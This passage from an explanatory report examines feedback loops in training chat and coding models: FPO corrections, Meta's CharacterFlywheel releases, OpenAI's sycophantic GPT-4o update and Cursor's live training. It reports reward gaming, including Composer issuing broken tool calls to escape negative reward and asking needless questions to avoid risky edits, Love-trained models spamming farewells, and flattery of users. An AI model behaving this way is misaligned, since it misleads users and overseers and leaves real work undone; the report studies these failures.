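The exact adjustment is too expensive for large models, because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the reward model. Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) uses a simpler correction, based only on how judging an answer would change that answer's own score:

correction = −(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

U is the answer's true quality, and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the answer's score responds to changes in the reward model's weights. The correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. Because the correction ignores effects on other answers, it also removes the incentive in the cooking example.

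But this version requires a judgement of every candidate answer, which reward models are meant to make unnecessary. A "lookahead" version instead estimates the error by comparing the candidate's scores from the reward models before and after the last retraining. If the score dropped from 2.0 to 1.6, the old reward model probably overrated the answer and the new one may still do so, so the method subtracts a multiple of that 0.4 drop. For comparisons between two answers, it applies the same correction to the gap between their scores.

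Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO in simulations where they knew the true quality. In one, an output was a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affected quality, and the reward model was a weighted sum. The standard policy made more and more use of the 47 irrelevant numbers, and quality fell. With FPO, the policy ended close to the best output. A second simulation, which used a small neural network as the reward model, gave a similar result across five random seeds. In both simulations, FPO had access to the true quality.

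They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, for 500 rounds. In each round the policy wrote eight short answers to one question and trained on the one with the highest score, or the highest corrected score under FPO. A simulated judge compared that answer with one from a frozen model, and the result updated the final layer of the reward model. Afterwards, a different language model compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

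| Comparison with the standard loop | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the judge's help | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Some of the larger gain probably came from extra information rather than foresight, because that version of FPO consulted the judge about all eight candidates, while the standard loop chose by the reward model alone. The judge was also a frozen copy of the original Llama model and rated each answer by the probability that model assigned to it. Following the judge therefore kept the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. Some of the resulting answers were too cautious. When asked to complete the name of a federal state in the Gulf called "the United what?", the policy responded that it had no information.

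The lookahead result is more relevant to a live product because the method needs no extra judgements, but it is much weaker. The win rate is 52.5%, counting ties as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Both p-values account for random variation in the questions but not in the training, and the researchers trained each policy with a single random seed. The estimate of the error itself worked better, with the right sign for 93% of candidates and for more than 99% of those with larger errors.

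The team compared the trained policies only with one another, not with the original model. The experiment therefore shows that the corrections helped, but not that the standard loop made the language model worse. The evidence for alignment collapse comes from the proof and the small simulations.

### Do the theory's assumptions hold?

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, and has a single lowest point. Retraining then always leads to the same reward model, and a small change in the data moves that model smoothly. Neural network losses generally lack this property. Gauthier and colleagues measured the curvature of their small network's loss at 81 points during training and found at least one downward-curving direction every time.

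FPO's shortcut pointed the policy in the same direction as the formula with the full matrix at most of the points checked. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, where 1 means identical directions. This is useful evidence that the shortcut approximates the formula. But the formula relies on convexity, so the two could agree and both be wrong about what retraining does. A more direct test would retrain the reward model with and without certain answers and compare the change in scores with the prediction.

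The theory also assumes that the reward model trains almost to convergence between policy updates. The Llama experiment was far from meeting this assumption, since each round added a single comparison and the reward model's weights changed only once every four rounds. A live product that updates its policy far more often than its reward model may be even further from meeting it. Between retrainings, the policy trains against a fixed reward model, and the steering term describes only what happens at the next retraining.

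The theory is therefore better at explaining how the loop can fail than at predicting how much a particular product will suffer.

### The same loop can save labels

The continuous-updating experiment by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows the benefits of the same coupling. Its simulated judge was a reward model trained on real human feedback and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the Gemma policy. The judge converted its two scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and picked the winner at random according to that probability, so its choices were noisy, as people's are.

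For each of the 64 questions in a batch, the policy wrote 16 answers and the judge compared two of them. The reward model trained on the judge's choices, then scored all 16 answers to each question. The policy trained on the judged pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It then trained on further pairs from 64 new questions that the judge never saw, before the next batch began.

Stopping early or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse seen in earlier continuous algorithms, but produced a worse policy than the team's "affirmative nudge", a small positive constant added to each training signal. With a score gap of 1, a nudge of 0.02 (an invented value) would change the two training signals from +0.23 and −0.23 to +0.25 and −0.21.

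The paper doesn't establish why this works. One plausible reason is that repeated downward pushes can shift probability to answers that nobody has judged, as in the DPO simulation. The nudge makes the upward pushes slightly stronger, which favours answers the policy already writes. If this explanation is right, the collapse probably came from how the policy was updated rather than from the reward model's errors becoming entrenched. The nudge shouldn't be taken as a remedy for alignment collapse.

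The choice of pairs also mattered. In the best version, 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which answer would win, and the judge saw the pair on which they disagreed most. For a question about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the method would send the judge "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. Choosing pairs this way directs labels to what the reward model doesn't know, and it contributed to the more than tenfold saving in comparisons over offline training. The paper also predicts a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but that figure comes from extending the fitted curves far beyond the data.

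*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that an improving policy produces useful training data. The researchers retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model during policy training without new human labels. The reward model sorted the policy's answers into those above and below its expected score for each question, then trained on them, leaving out the close calls at first. Its average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, but only to 76.5% when the researchers froze the policy so that its answers stopped changing.

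These gains are small, and simpler ways of reusing the reward model's own scores did worse. Treating the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the winner and loser of a comparison brought almost no improvement, and replacing the learned expectation with each group's average score cut accuracy to about 69%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also reports limited benefits from retraining a reward model on labels it generated itself. Fresh outputs show where the reward model is uncertain, but the right answers usually have to come from another source.

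### How much data should come from the current policy?

Too much on-policy data can cause problems even if every judgement is perfect. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed repeated rounds of IPO, a relative of DPO, and found two kinds of failure, depending on what people prefer.

When preferences run in a circle, the policy can chase them forever. Suppose people choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. With a fixed reference policy, the system starts to oscillate when

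a × β × λ > √3

where a is the margin over an even split (0.2 here), β is the strength of each update relative to the KL penalty, and λ is the share of judged answers that come from the current policy. If all of them do, oscillation starts when β exceeds 8.7. If half come from a fixed source, β can be twice as high. (A reference policy that moves with the policy makes oscillation more likely.)

When people agree on a clear ranking, the policy concentrates on the top answer, and more on-policy data or stronger updates increase the concentration. This is harmless if the top answer is best for everyone. But a policy that always gives the same answer produces no contrasting pairs, so new comparisons can't show that tastes have changed or that the ranking was wrong.

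Chen and colleagues found both patterns in simulations based on human ratings of real answers. They used 118 sets of four answers with circular preferences and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. The circular cases may overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers randomly chose the quality, such as correctness or clarity, that decided each comparison.

### What seems to decide the outcome

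The two main language-model experiments used the same basic loop under very different conditions:

| | Gauthier and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
| Trainable part of the reward model | Final layer only | Whole network, as large as the policy |
| Comparisons | 500, one per round | Up to 200,000, in batches of 64 |
| What the judge compared | The selected answer and one from a frozen model | In the best version, the two answers with the most uncertain result |
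| Judge | Frozen copy of the starting policy | Reward model built on a much larger model |

The evidence is most direct for the reward model's capacity, because widening the network almost eliminated the collapse in a controlled test. Keeping old data also helped in that test, but it may matter less for a large reward model, since DeepMind's continuous method updated on each batch as it arrived and still did well.

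The choice of which answers to compare probably matters as much. Comparing mostly the highest-scoring answers shows whether they are overrated, but reveals little about the alternatives. DeepMind's method instead selected comparisons by disagreement, and so gathered evidence where the reward model was weakest. Nobody has yet varied capacity, data retention and the choice of comparisons together in a large language model, so their relative importance is unknown.

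Both experiments also relied on simulated judges to define quality during training. In the DeepMind experiment, the same judge measured the final win rate, so the experiment couldn't have detected a flaw that the judge rewarded. Neither judge changed its standards in response to the policy, whereas people who use a product every day might.

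## What happened when Meta trained a live chat model against its reward models?

CharacterFlywheel is the fullest published account of this loop running on real users. It describes how Meta trained the model behind its AI characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People made these characters in AI Studio by giving an AI a name, a personality and a tone for others to chat with. AI Studio launched in the United States on 29 July 2024 (Meta, 2024). In August 2026 Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, though existing ones stay active.

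A chat with a fictional character rarely has a correct answer to check against, so the team judged success by engagement, meaning how often and how much people chatted.

### How Meta trained each version

The team built versions V1 to V15 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and April 2025. V8 was the first release after the launch, and later versions followed roughly every three to six weeks.

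The main reward models were trained on annotators' choices and came in two forms. A pointwise model scores a single reply, while a pairwise model reads two replies and predicts which one an annotator would choose. Meta used the scores at two stages of training.

The first was rejection sampling, which uses best-of-n sampling to make training examples. The team took recent prompts from users, had candidate models write several replies to each, and kept the highest-scoring reply if it passed a fixed threshold. They then trained the new version to imitate these replies, some of which came from 405-billion-parameter models that Meta trained in parallel but didn't deploy. The team rebuilt the set of examples for every version so that it matched current traffic.

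Meta first ran a small round of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems. It then used reinforcement learning to train the policy on its own replies to the last message of logged conversations, with a penalty on KL divergence from the moving average of earlier versions.

In a live test, training on prompts from the latest model version's traffic produced 10.6% more engagement depth than training on prompts from older versions' traffic.

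The team also wanted prompts that the policy handled badly, and at first chose those whose replies had low average scores. But scores learned from comparisons are of little use for comparing different prompts. Long conversations scored low regardless of quality, and the method picked four times too many romantic and role-playing prompts. Choosing prompts whose replies varied widely in score worked better.

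Conversations came from internal traffic, which included mildly adversarial chats by employees and domain experts, and from user traffic from the public. For each source, the team tracked a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. One chart caption in the paper describes separate reward models trained on the two sources, while the main text mostly refers to win rates "on" each source.

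### Eight releases

Each release went through a seven-day A/B test. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. The table gives the change in each, with its approximate 95% margin, and the pointwise reward model's win rates:

| Version | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
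|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

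Meta's headline result is that seven of the eight deployed versions improved engagement. This is true for both breadth and depth of engagement, but the exception is V8 for breadth and V12 for depth. On each measure, five of the eight versions had gains clearly above zero.

Some of the improvement came from picture features rather than from training on a score. V9 introduced pictures on request, and in the team's own test that feature raised breadth by 1.7%, which is V9's entire gain. V10 let the model send pictures unprompted, which the team calls the main source of that version's improvement. V11, V13 and V14 are better evidence that the training worked, although other parts of the recipe also changed.

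The reward model was already overstating progress before the launch. From V2 to V7, human raters preferred each new version to the previous one 51.3% of the time on average, while the reward model scored the new version higher 56.3% of the time. Human raters are inconsistent, which pulls their figure towards 50%, so the true gains were probably larger than 51.3% suggests. Even so, a team relying only on the reward model would have expected users to notice much more improvement than the raters did.

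### Version 12

V12, released on 25 November 2024, had the highest user-traffic win rate of any version, at 70.7%, but brought no measurable benefit. Breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%. The margin of error on that fall runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%, so the harm may have been only slight.

On internal traffic, meanwhile, the win rate dropped to 43.7%, so the reward model scored the old version's replies higher more often than not. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably, and that the policy had overfitted to the user traffic used to train the reward model.

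"Overfitting" may be the wrong word, because the team kept its evaluation conversations separate from its training conversations, and V12 scored very well on the unseen user prompts. By Lambert's distinction this is over-optimisation, because a second evaluation exposed the problem and those prompts didn't. The paper is unclear about what that second evaluation was. If there were two reward models, the policy had learned to score well on one at the expense of its score on the other. If one model scored two sets of prompts, V12 had improved on the public's kind of conversation and got worse on the testers' kind, and the reward model measured only the second change correctly.

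Few of the team's other measurements showed a problem. V12's replies were no longer than V11's, at about 50 tokens, so the policy hadn't learned to ramble, which is a common failure. Unnecessary refusals had become slightly rarer on both kinds of traffic. The team ran side-by-side human comparisons only before the launch, so none covered V12, and we can't tell whether careful judges would have found it worse than V11, about the same, or better in ways that didn't affect how much people chatted.

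### How good is the 65% rule?

After V12, the team adopted two safeguards. It watches for a large gap between the two win rates and tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%.

A ceiling makes sense in principle because reward models fail on unfamiliar outputs. But the evidence for this particular number is very weak, since it comes from one failure among eight releases and the team's own results partly contradict it.

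V11, V12 and V14 exceeded 65% on user traffic. V11 and V14 brought the project's two largest gains in breadth, and a strict ceiling would have blocked both. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within the limits, but V14 did so only on the pairwise reward model (64.0%), not on the pointwise one (68.1%). A 70% ceiling, which they mention elsewhere, would have blocked only V12. But V14 was just 2.6 points below V12, and if the team measured win rates on 1,000 prompts, that difference could easily be chance.

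Among the seven versions other than V12, those with higher user-traffic win rates tended to gain more breadth (correlation about 0.85). Seven points can't establish much, and the picture features make the comparison harder to interpret. Still, this is what one would expect if the score was informative over most of its range and then failed abruptly, and it gives no reason to prefer 60% to 65%.

The gap between the two win rates looks more useful. It was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14, the next largest. Both win rates can be calculated before release, so this check could have flagged V12 before any user received it. However, the team chose the check after seeing that V12 was bad, and it has identified only that one bad version.

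A proper test would give several checkpoints from a single training run, with win rates from perhaps 55% to 75%, to different random groups of users. Nie and colleagues report no such test, so the fall in V12 could have come from something else that changed in that release, and the recovery in V13 from new data instead of gentler optimisation.

The ceiling also limits the size of each step but not the total drift. Suppose eight releases in a row each beat their predecessor 60% of the time. If one unchanging reward model judged them all and the Bradley-Terry formula held exactly, it would prefer the last version to the starting model about 96% of the time. Every release would have met the ideal, but the policy could still have drifted far enough to make the reward model's scores unreliable. Meta retrains its reward models between versions, which reduces this risk to the extent that the new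 comparisons catch the errors.

In a later Meta study, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of whether a learned score can predict live results. They compared a model's predictions of whether users would come back with the outcomes of live experiments on a deployed assistant. In the main test of 113 comparisons, the raw score pointed clearly in the wrong direction 31 times, all in comparisons between models from different capability tiers. A corrected score, which accounted for the tier and some other facts known before launch, made no such errors.

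CharacterFlywheel's versions share a base model, so comparisons between them resemble the 78 comparisons within a tier, where even the raw score was never clearly wrong about which model was better. But Li and colleagues used their score only for measurement, whereas Meta had trained V12 to raise the score that was wrong about it. The 78 comparisons are therefore weak evidence of how reliable a score is for models trained to raise it.

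### The emojis

Nie and colleagues also report that emoji use spiked in V11 and V12, so much that replies seemed templated and inauthentic. They say they reduced it over the next three versions by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, but according to their chart, the share of V15's replies containing emojis was still more than three times V1's.

The paper's table of results shows no such spike: emojis appeared in 20.2% of V10's replies, 15.9% of V11's and 16.7% of V12's. The chart probably covers prompts from the public and the table internal ones. In any case, emojis can't be the whole explanation for V12's failure, since V11 also used them often and raised depth by 18.2%.

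The reward model was the most obvious possible cause. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour features such as emojis, lists and bold text, and that biasing less than 1% of the training data is enough to bias a reward model significantly. A policy can easily exploit this bias, because adding an emoji is simpler than writing a better reply.

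Meta's team tested this explanation by deleting every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

The team's explanation is that language models imitate the style of the conversation so far, and the training prompts came from real chats whose earlier turns often contained emojis. This would create a feedback loop even if the reward model had no errors. The policy would use emojis, its replies would become the history in the next batch of logged conversations, and the next version would train on that history and use more.

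The experiment shows that a feature can spread even when it is hidden from the reward model, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Imitation explains why a policy would use some emojis, but doesn't fully explain why the number more than doubled during training on similar prompts. The reward model still scored the words, and if it gave higher scores to an excitable tone, emojis may have increased with that tone. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed a second run with emojis also removed from the conversation histories, and it doesn't report one.

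Its practical response covers both possibilities. The team now keeps a changing list of stylistic features, such as the number of emojis or the presence of a phrase like "I feel like", and checks each one in several places:

- In the human comparisons, it looks for features that are more common in the chosen replies than in the rejected ones.
- In rejection sampling, it looks for features that are more common in the replies that pass.
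- In the policy's own outputs, it measures each feature after every stage of training, to find the stage that changed it.

The policy overused certain expressions, with "OMG" in about 4% of replies and "mind blown" in about 3%. A program that removed such phrases from the training examples and the reinforcement learning prompts cut their use by 60% in live traffic. That result fits the imitation theory, though the program cleaned both kinds of data at once.

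Monitoring of this sort detects only the features someone has thought to list. Counting emojis, for example, would not have revealed that the reward model also favoured English replies to Hindi messages. The team found the failures in live traffic and collected extra comparisons to correct the bias. These comparisons and new training examples reduced the share of replies in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard test set.

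### Did more engagement help anyone?

V11 and V14 count as successes because engagement rose, and V12 counts as a failure because it didn't. The case therefore shows a reward model's score diverging from engagement. It can't show whether engagement had also diverged from what was good for users, because the published results for the 15 versions include no measure of user wellbeing.

Besides engagement, adherence to character instructions also improved. Another language model judged that 26.6% of replies broke a character's instructions in V2, compared with 5.8% in V8. Users presumably want a character to behave as described, but this measures how the product behaves rather than how it affects people.

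Li and colleagues, who work at the same company, say that engagement is not the same as user welfare. Their score predicts whether someone will return within six hours, but they note that a person may return because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't.

Conversation depth can rise for bad reasons. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who had been drawn into delusions while using chatbots. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long, and after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience it was more than 50% longer. These are correlations in an unusual group of users, and people who are already deeply involved may prompt such messages. But a policy that learned to produce these messages could look like an improvement in a test that measures depth.

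The best experimental evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the same base model as Meta, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They adjusted its internal activations to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

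In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people who talked to these versions reported more sadness at parting from the AI and more desire for AI companionship in future. They didn't find the AI more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who talked to the colder versions.

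Meta's A/B tests lasted seven days. If character chat follows the same pattern, a one-week test measures a warmer model's appeal near its peak and ends before most of the decline. However, Kirk and colleagues measured ratings in short, scheduled conversations, not how much people chose to chat, and their participants weren't AI Studio users.

Evidence on longer-term harm is more limited. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who kept up intensive use of AI companions later reported lower well-being, though the associations were very small. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other causes.

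Engagement may be a reasonable target in some products. *SAGE* (2026) describes Ash, a mental health chatbot whose developers adjust its instructions to bring more users back the next day. They cite evidence that Ash users who engage more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire, and they consider retention an adequate proxy for benefit. This doesn't prove that raising retention would make anyone better, because people who are recovering may find it easier to keep using the app. But Ash's developers at least have a health measure to compare with engagement, while the published CharacterFlywheel results include no equivalent.

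## Can users' own reactions serve as the reward?

Meta's character team relied mainly on reward models trained on paid annotators' choices. A company can instead take the reward from users' own reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks, emoji reactions or the edits they keep.

### The case for real users

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person directing the work, and that a model built to imitate users would add its own errors. Training on live use avoids both problems because the users and their tasks are real.

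Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, point out that paid annotators follow written guidelines and may not share everyday users' priorities. Reactions come directly from users and cost Meta nothing. Users of Meta AI, its general assistant, give a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages, but the team still had 100,000 of these reactions to train on.

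One drawback is that users see a single answer instead of comparing two, so a thumbs-down may be about the topic or an earlier reply. To estimate how much accuracy is lost without comparisons, Han and colleagues took a public set of human comparisons and deleted one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers, labelled good or bad, was only 3% less accurate at ranking new pairs than one trained on the full comparisons. Real reactions would probably reduce accuracy more, because the labels in the test still came from people who had seen both answers.

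Reactions can also be predictable. The same team trained a reward model to estimate how likely a reply was to receive a Love reaction, then used it to score ten versions of the assistant. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions measured in A/B tests. This is evidence that the score works as a measurement, but the developers hadn't directly optimised any of the ten versions for Love reactions, so the result doesn't show what happens when a policy is trained on the score.

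Cursor had an early success with Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that live training produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

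The best-known failure involved an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

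OpenAI's engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one update. The reinforcement learning stage uses several reward signals, and the weight given to each affects the model's behaviour. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but the combination may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

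Changes that look harmless separately can together make a reward favour flattery. Suppose the existing reward gives a flattering answer 0.5 points less than a plain one, and two changes each raise the reward for flattery by 0.3. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.2 points lower, so testing each one separately reveals no problem. With both, it scores 0.1 points higher, and training starts to increase flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting policy's high-reward answers.

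OpenAI didn't explain how it turned clicks into a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that the company trained a reward model to predict clicks, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. An outside annotator has less reason to favour an answer that flatters the person who wrote the prompt.

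In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a firmer conclusion by teams at OpenAI, who examined the changes in the update after the rollback and decided they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Neither of the company's public statements includes a test that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

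### Why the checks didn't stop it

OpenAI says that its offline tests generally looked good and that the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back each day. Some expert testers, however, felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the journalists that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. In both accounts, the company had no sycophancy test in its release process, and managers launched the update because the measured results were positive.

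Complaints began almost immediately. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company described that version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored March version was one of those updates, and OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

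Meta's A/B test revealed the problem with V12 because engagement didn't rise with the score, but the GPT-4o update pleased the users who tested it. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people too much.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help, depending on how it measures satisfaction. Daily return rates wouldn't have prevented this release, since they favoured it.

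### What training for Love reactions did

OpenAI changed several things at once, but Han and colleagues at Meta ran a cleaner experiment. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how heavily they weighted the Love score. Each version also trained on a helpfulness score and a safety score, both learned from annotators' comparisons. The team then randomly assigned users to one of the three and collected at least a million prompts for each:

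| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is large in relative terms, but it means about 128 Love reactions per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 37%, and the interval for the moderate version runs from 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

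Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero. The gap between scores is easier to interpret. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, so if the Bradley-Terry formula holds, annotators would choose the baseline's answer over the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and over the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

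The growing number of farewells was a form of gaming. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, so the policy learned to produce farewells. In one example, the model answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. In another, it answered a series of meaningless messages with repeated goodbyes.

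The team reported visible gaming only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version showed about 60% of the aggressive version's increase in "bye", and both asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The moderate setting therefore seems to have made the behaviour less obvious without preventing it.

The policy also became more cheerful, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The Love model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped with the refusals, so the team relied on the separate safety score.

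The problem in this experiment was the choice of reaction. Love reactions did increase in the live test, so the experiment doesn't show a learned score that stopped predicting them. Han and colleagues had chosen love reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That correlation could simply mean that satisfied people give more love reactions, and the published A/B results don't show whether users came back more often to the versions that received more of them.

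The team suggests a possible fix but didn't test it. The Love score would count only when the helpfulness score is already high. A farewell would then earn a reward at the natural end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting.

### Four biases in predicted reactions

Meta's character team tried a wider range of signals. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict Love reactions, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases that made such models unsuitable as direct rewards:

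- Delayed feedback: users often ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer. The model learns that long, complete-looking answers earn approval and that questions don't, even when the question made the good answer possible.
- End-of-conversation flattery: people tend to click thumbs-up at the end, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The model then rewards pleasantries, as it did in the Love experiment.
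- Uneven label ratios: some uses attract a much higher share of positive reactions than others. If romantic role-play received 90% positive reactions and picture requests 60%, a model could predict many reactions well just by recognising the kind of conversation.
- Earlier-turn sentiment: a user who was already happy is more likely to react well to the next reply. The model learns to detect the user's mood and pays too little attention to the reply it should be judging.

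These biases probably do different kinds of damage. Delayed feedback and flattery change the ranking of two replies to the same message, so they push the policy towards worse behaviour. The kind of conversation and the user's earlier mood are usually the same for every reply to a given message, so their effect mostly cancels when training compares those replies. The signal that remains is more weak than harmful. The exception is a reply that changes the kind of conversation, for example by turning an ordinary chat romantic.

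Testing the prediction models on past versions gave little warning of V12's failure. In a small study, the models that predicted whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up largely agreed with the main reward model, and their scores trended upwards from V7 to V12.

After that failure, Meta kept the two models out of direct reinforcement learning and used them only to provide additional scores when choosing replies for the policy to imitate. This limits gaming because the choice is restricted to replies that existing models have written. Reinforcement learning would keep producing new replies and strengthening those the prediction model overrated.

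### Cursor's live training of Composer

Cursor based Composer's reward directly on users' responses to its work. In an A/B test that Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026, live training made Composer 1.5's code 2.28% more likely to remain in the project. Users also sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

These are useful improvements if they hold up, but Cursor gives no margins of error. The first measure, the share of edits that survive, can also rise because a model attempts only safe edits, even if it leaves more of the difficult work undone. Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point, and Cursor had to correct it.

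The first exploit involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read files or run programs. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples received no negative reward.

Suppose success gets a reward of +1, failure gets −1, and a discarded example, such as a broken call, has the same effect as a reward of 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt gets −0.6 on average (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1), so a broken call is better. The same is true of any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also gets −1, an honest attempt is always at least as good.

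The second exploit was harder to spot because it involved asking clarifying questions, which programmers want when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to postpone risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse choice, however unnecessary the question. Cursor noticed the change in editing rates through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise them. It says the rate would otherwise have fallen sharply, but it hasn't published the old or new formula.

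Meta's prediction models and Cursor's reward both gave the wrong credit to clarifying questions, whose value appears only later. Meta's models undervalued these questions because the users they learned from saved their thumbs-up for the final answer. Cursor's reward overvalued them because it did not sufficiently penalise the model for never reaching a final answer.

One of Cursor's exploits came from the rule for discarding data, and the other came from the way the reward treated missing edits. Neither required a learned scorer to misjudge quality. A reward model that predicted every programmer's opinion perfectly would still have allowed the first exploit, because the pipeline removed the broken calls before they could count. Engineers therefore have to check the whole path from a user's action to the weight update, including the cases that produce no reward.

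### Can training target the users who are easiest to mislead?

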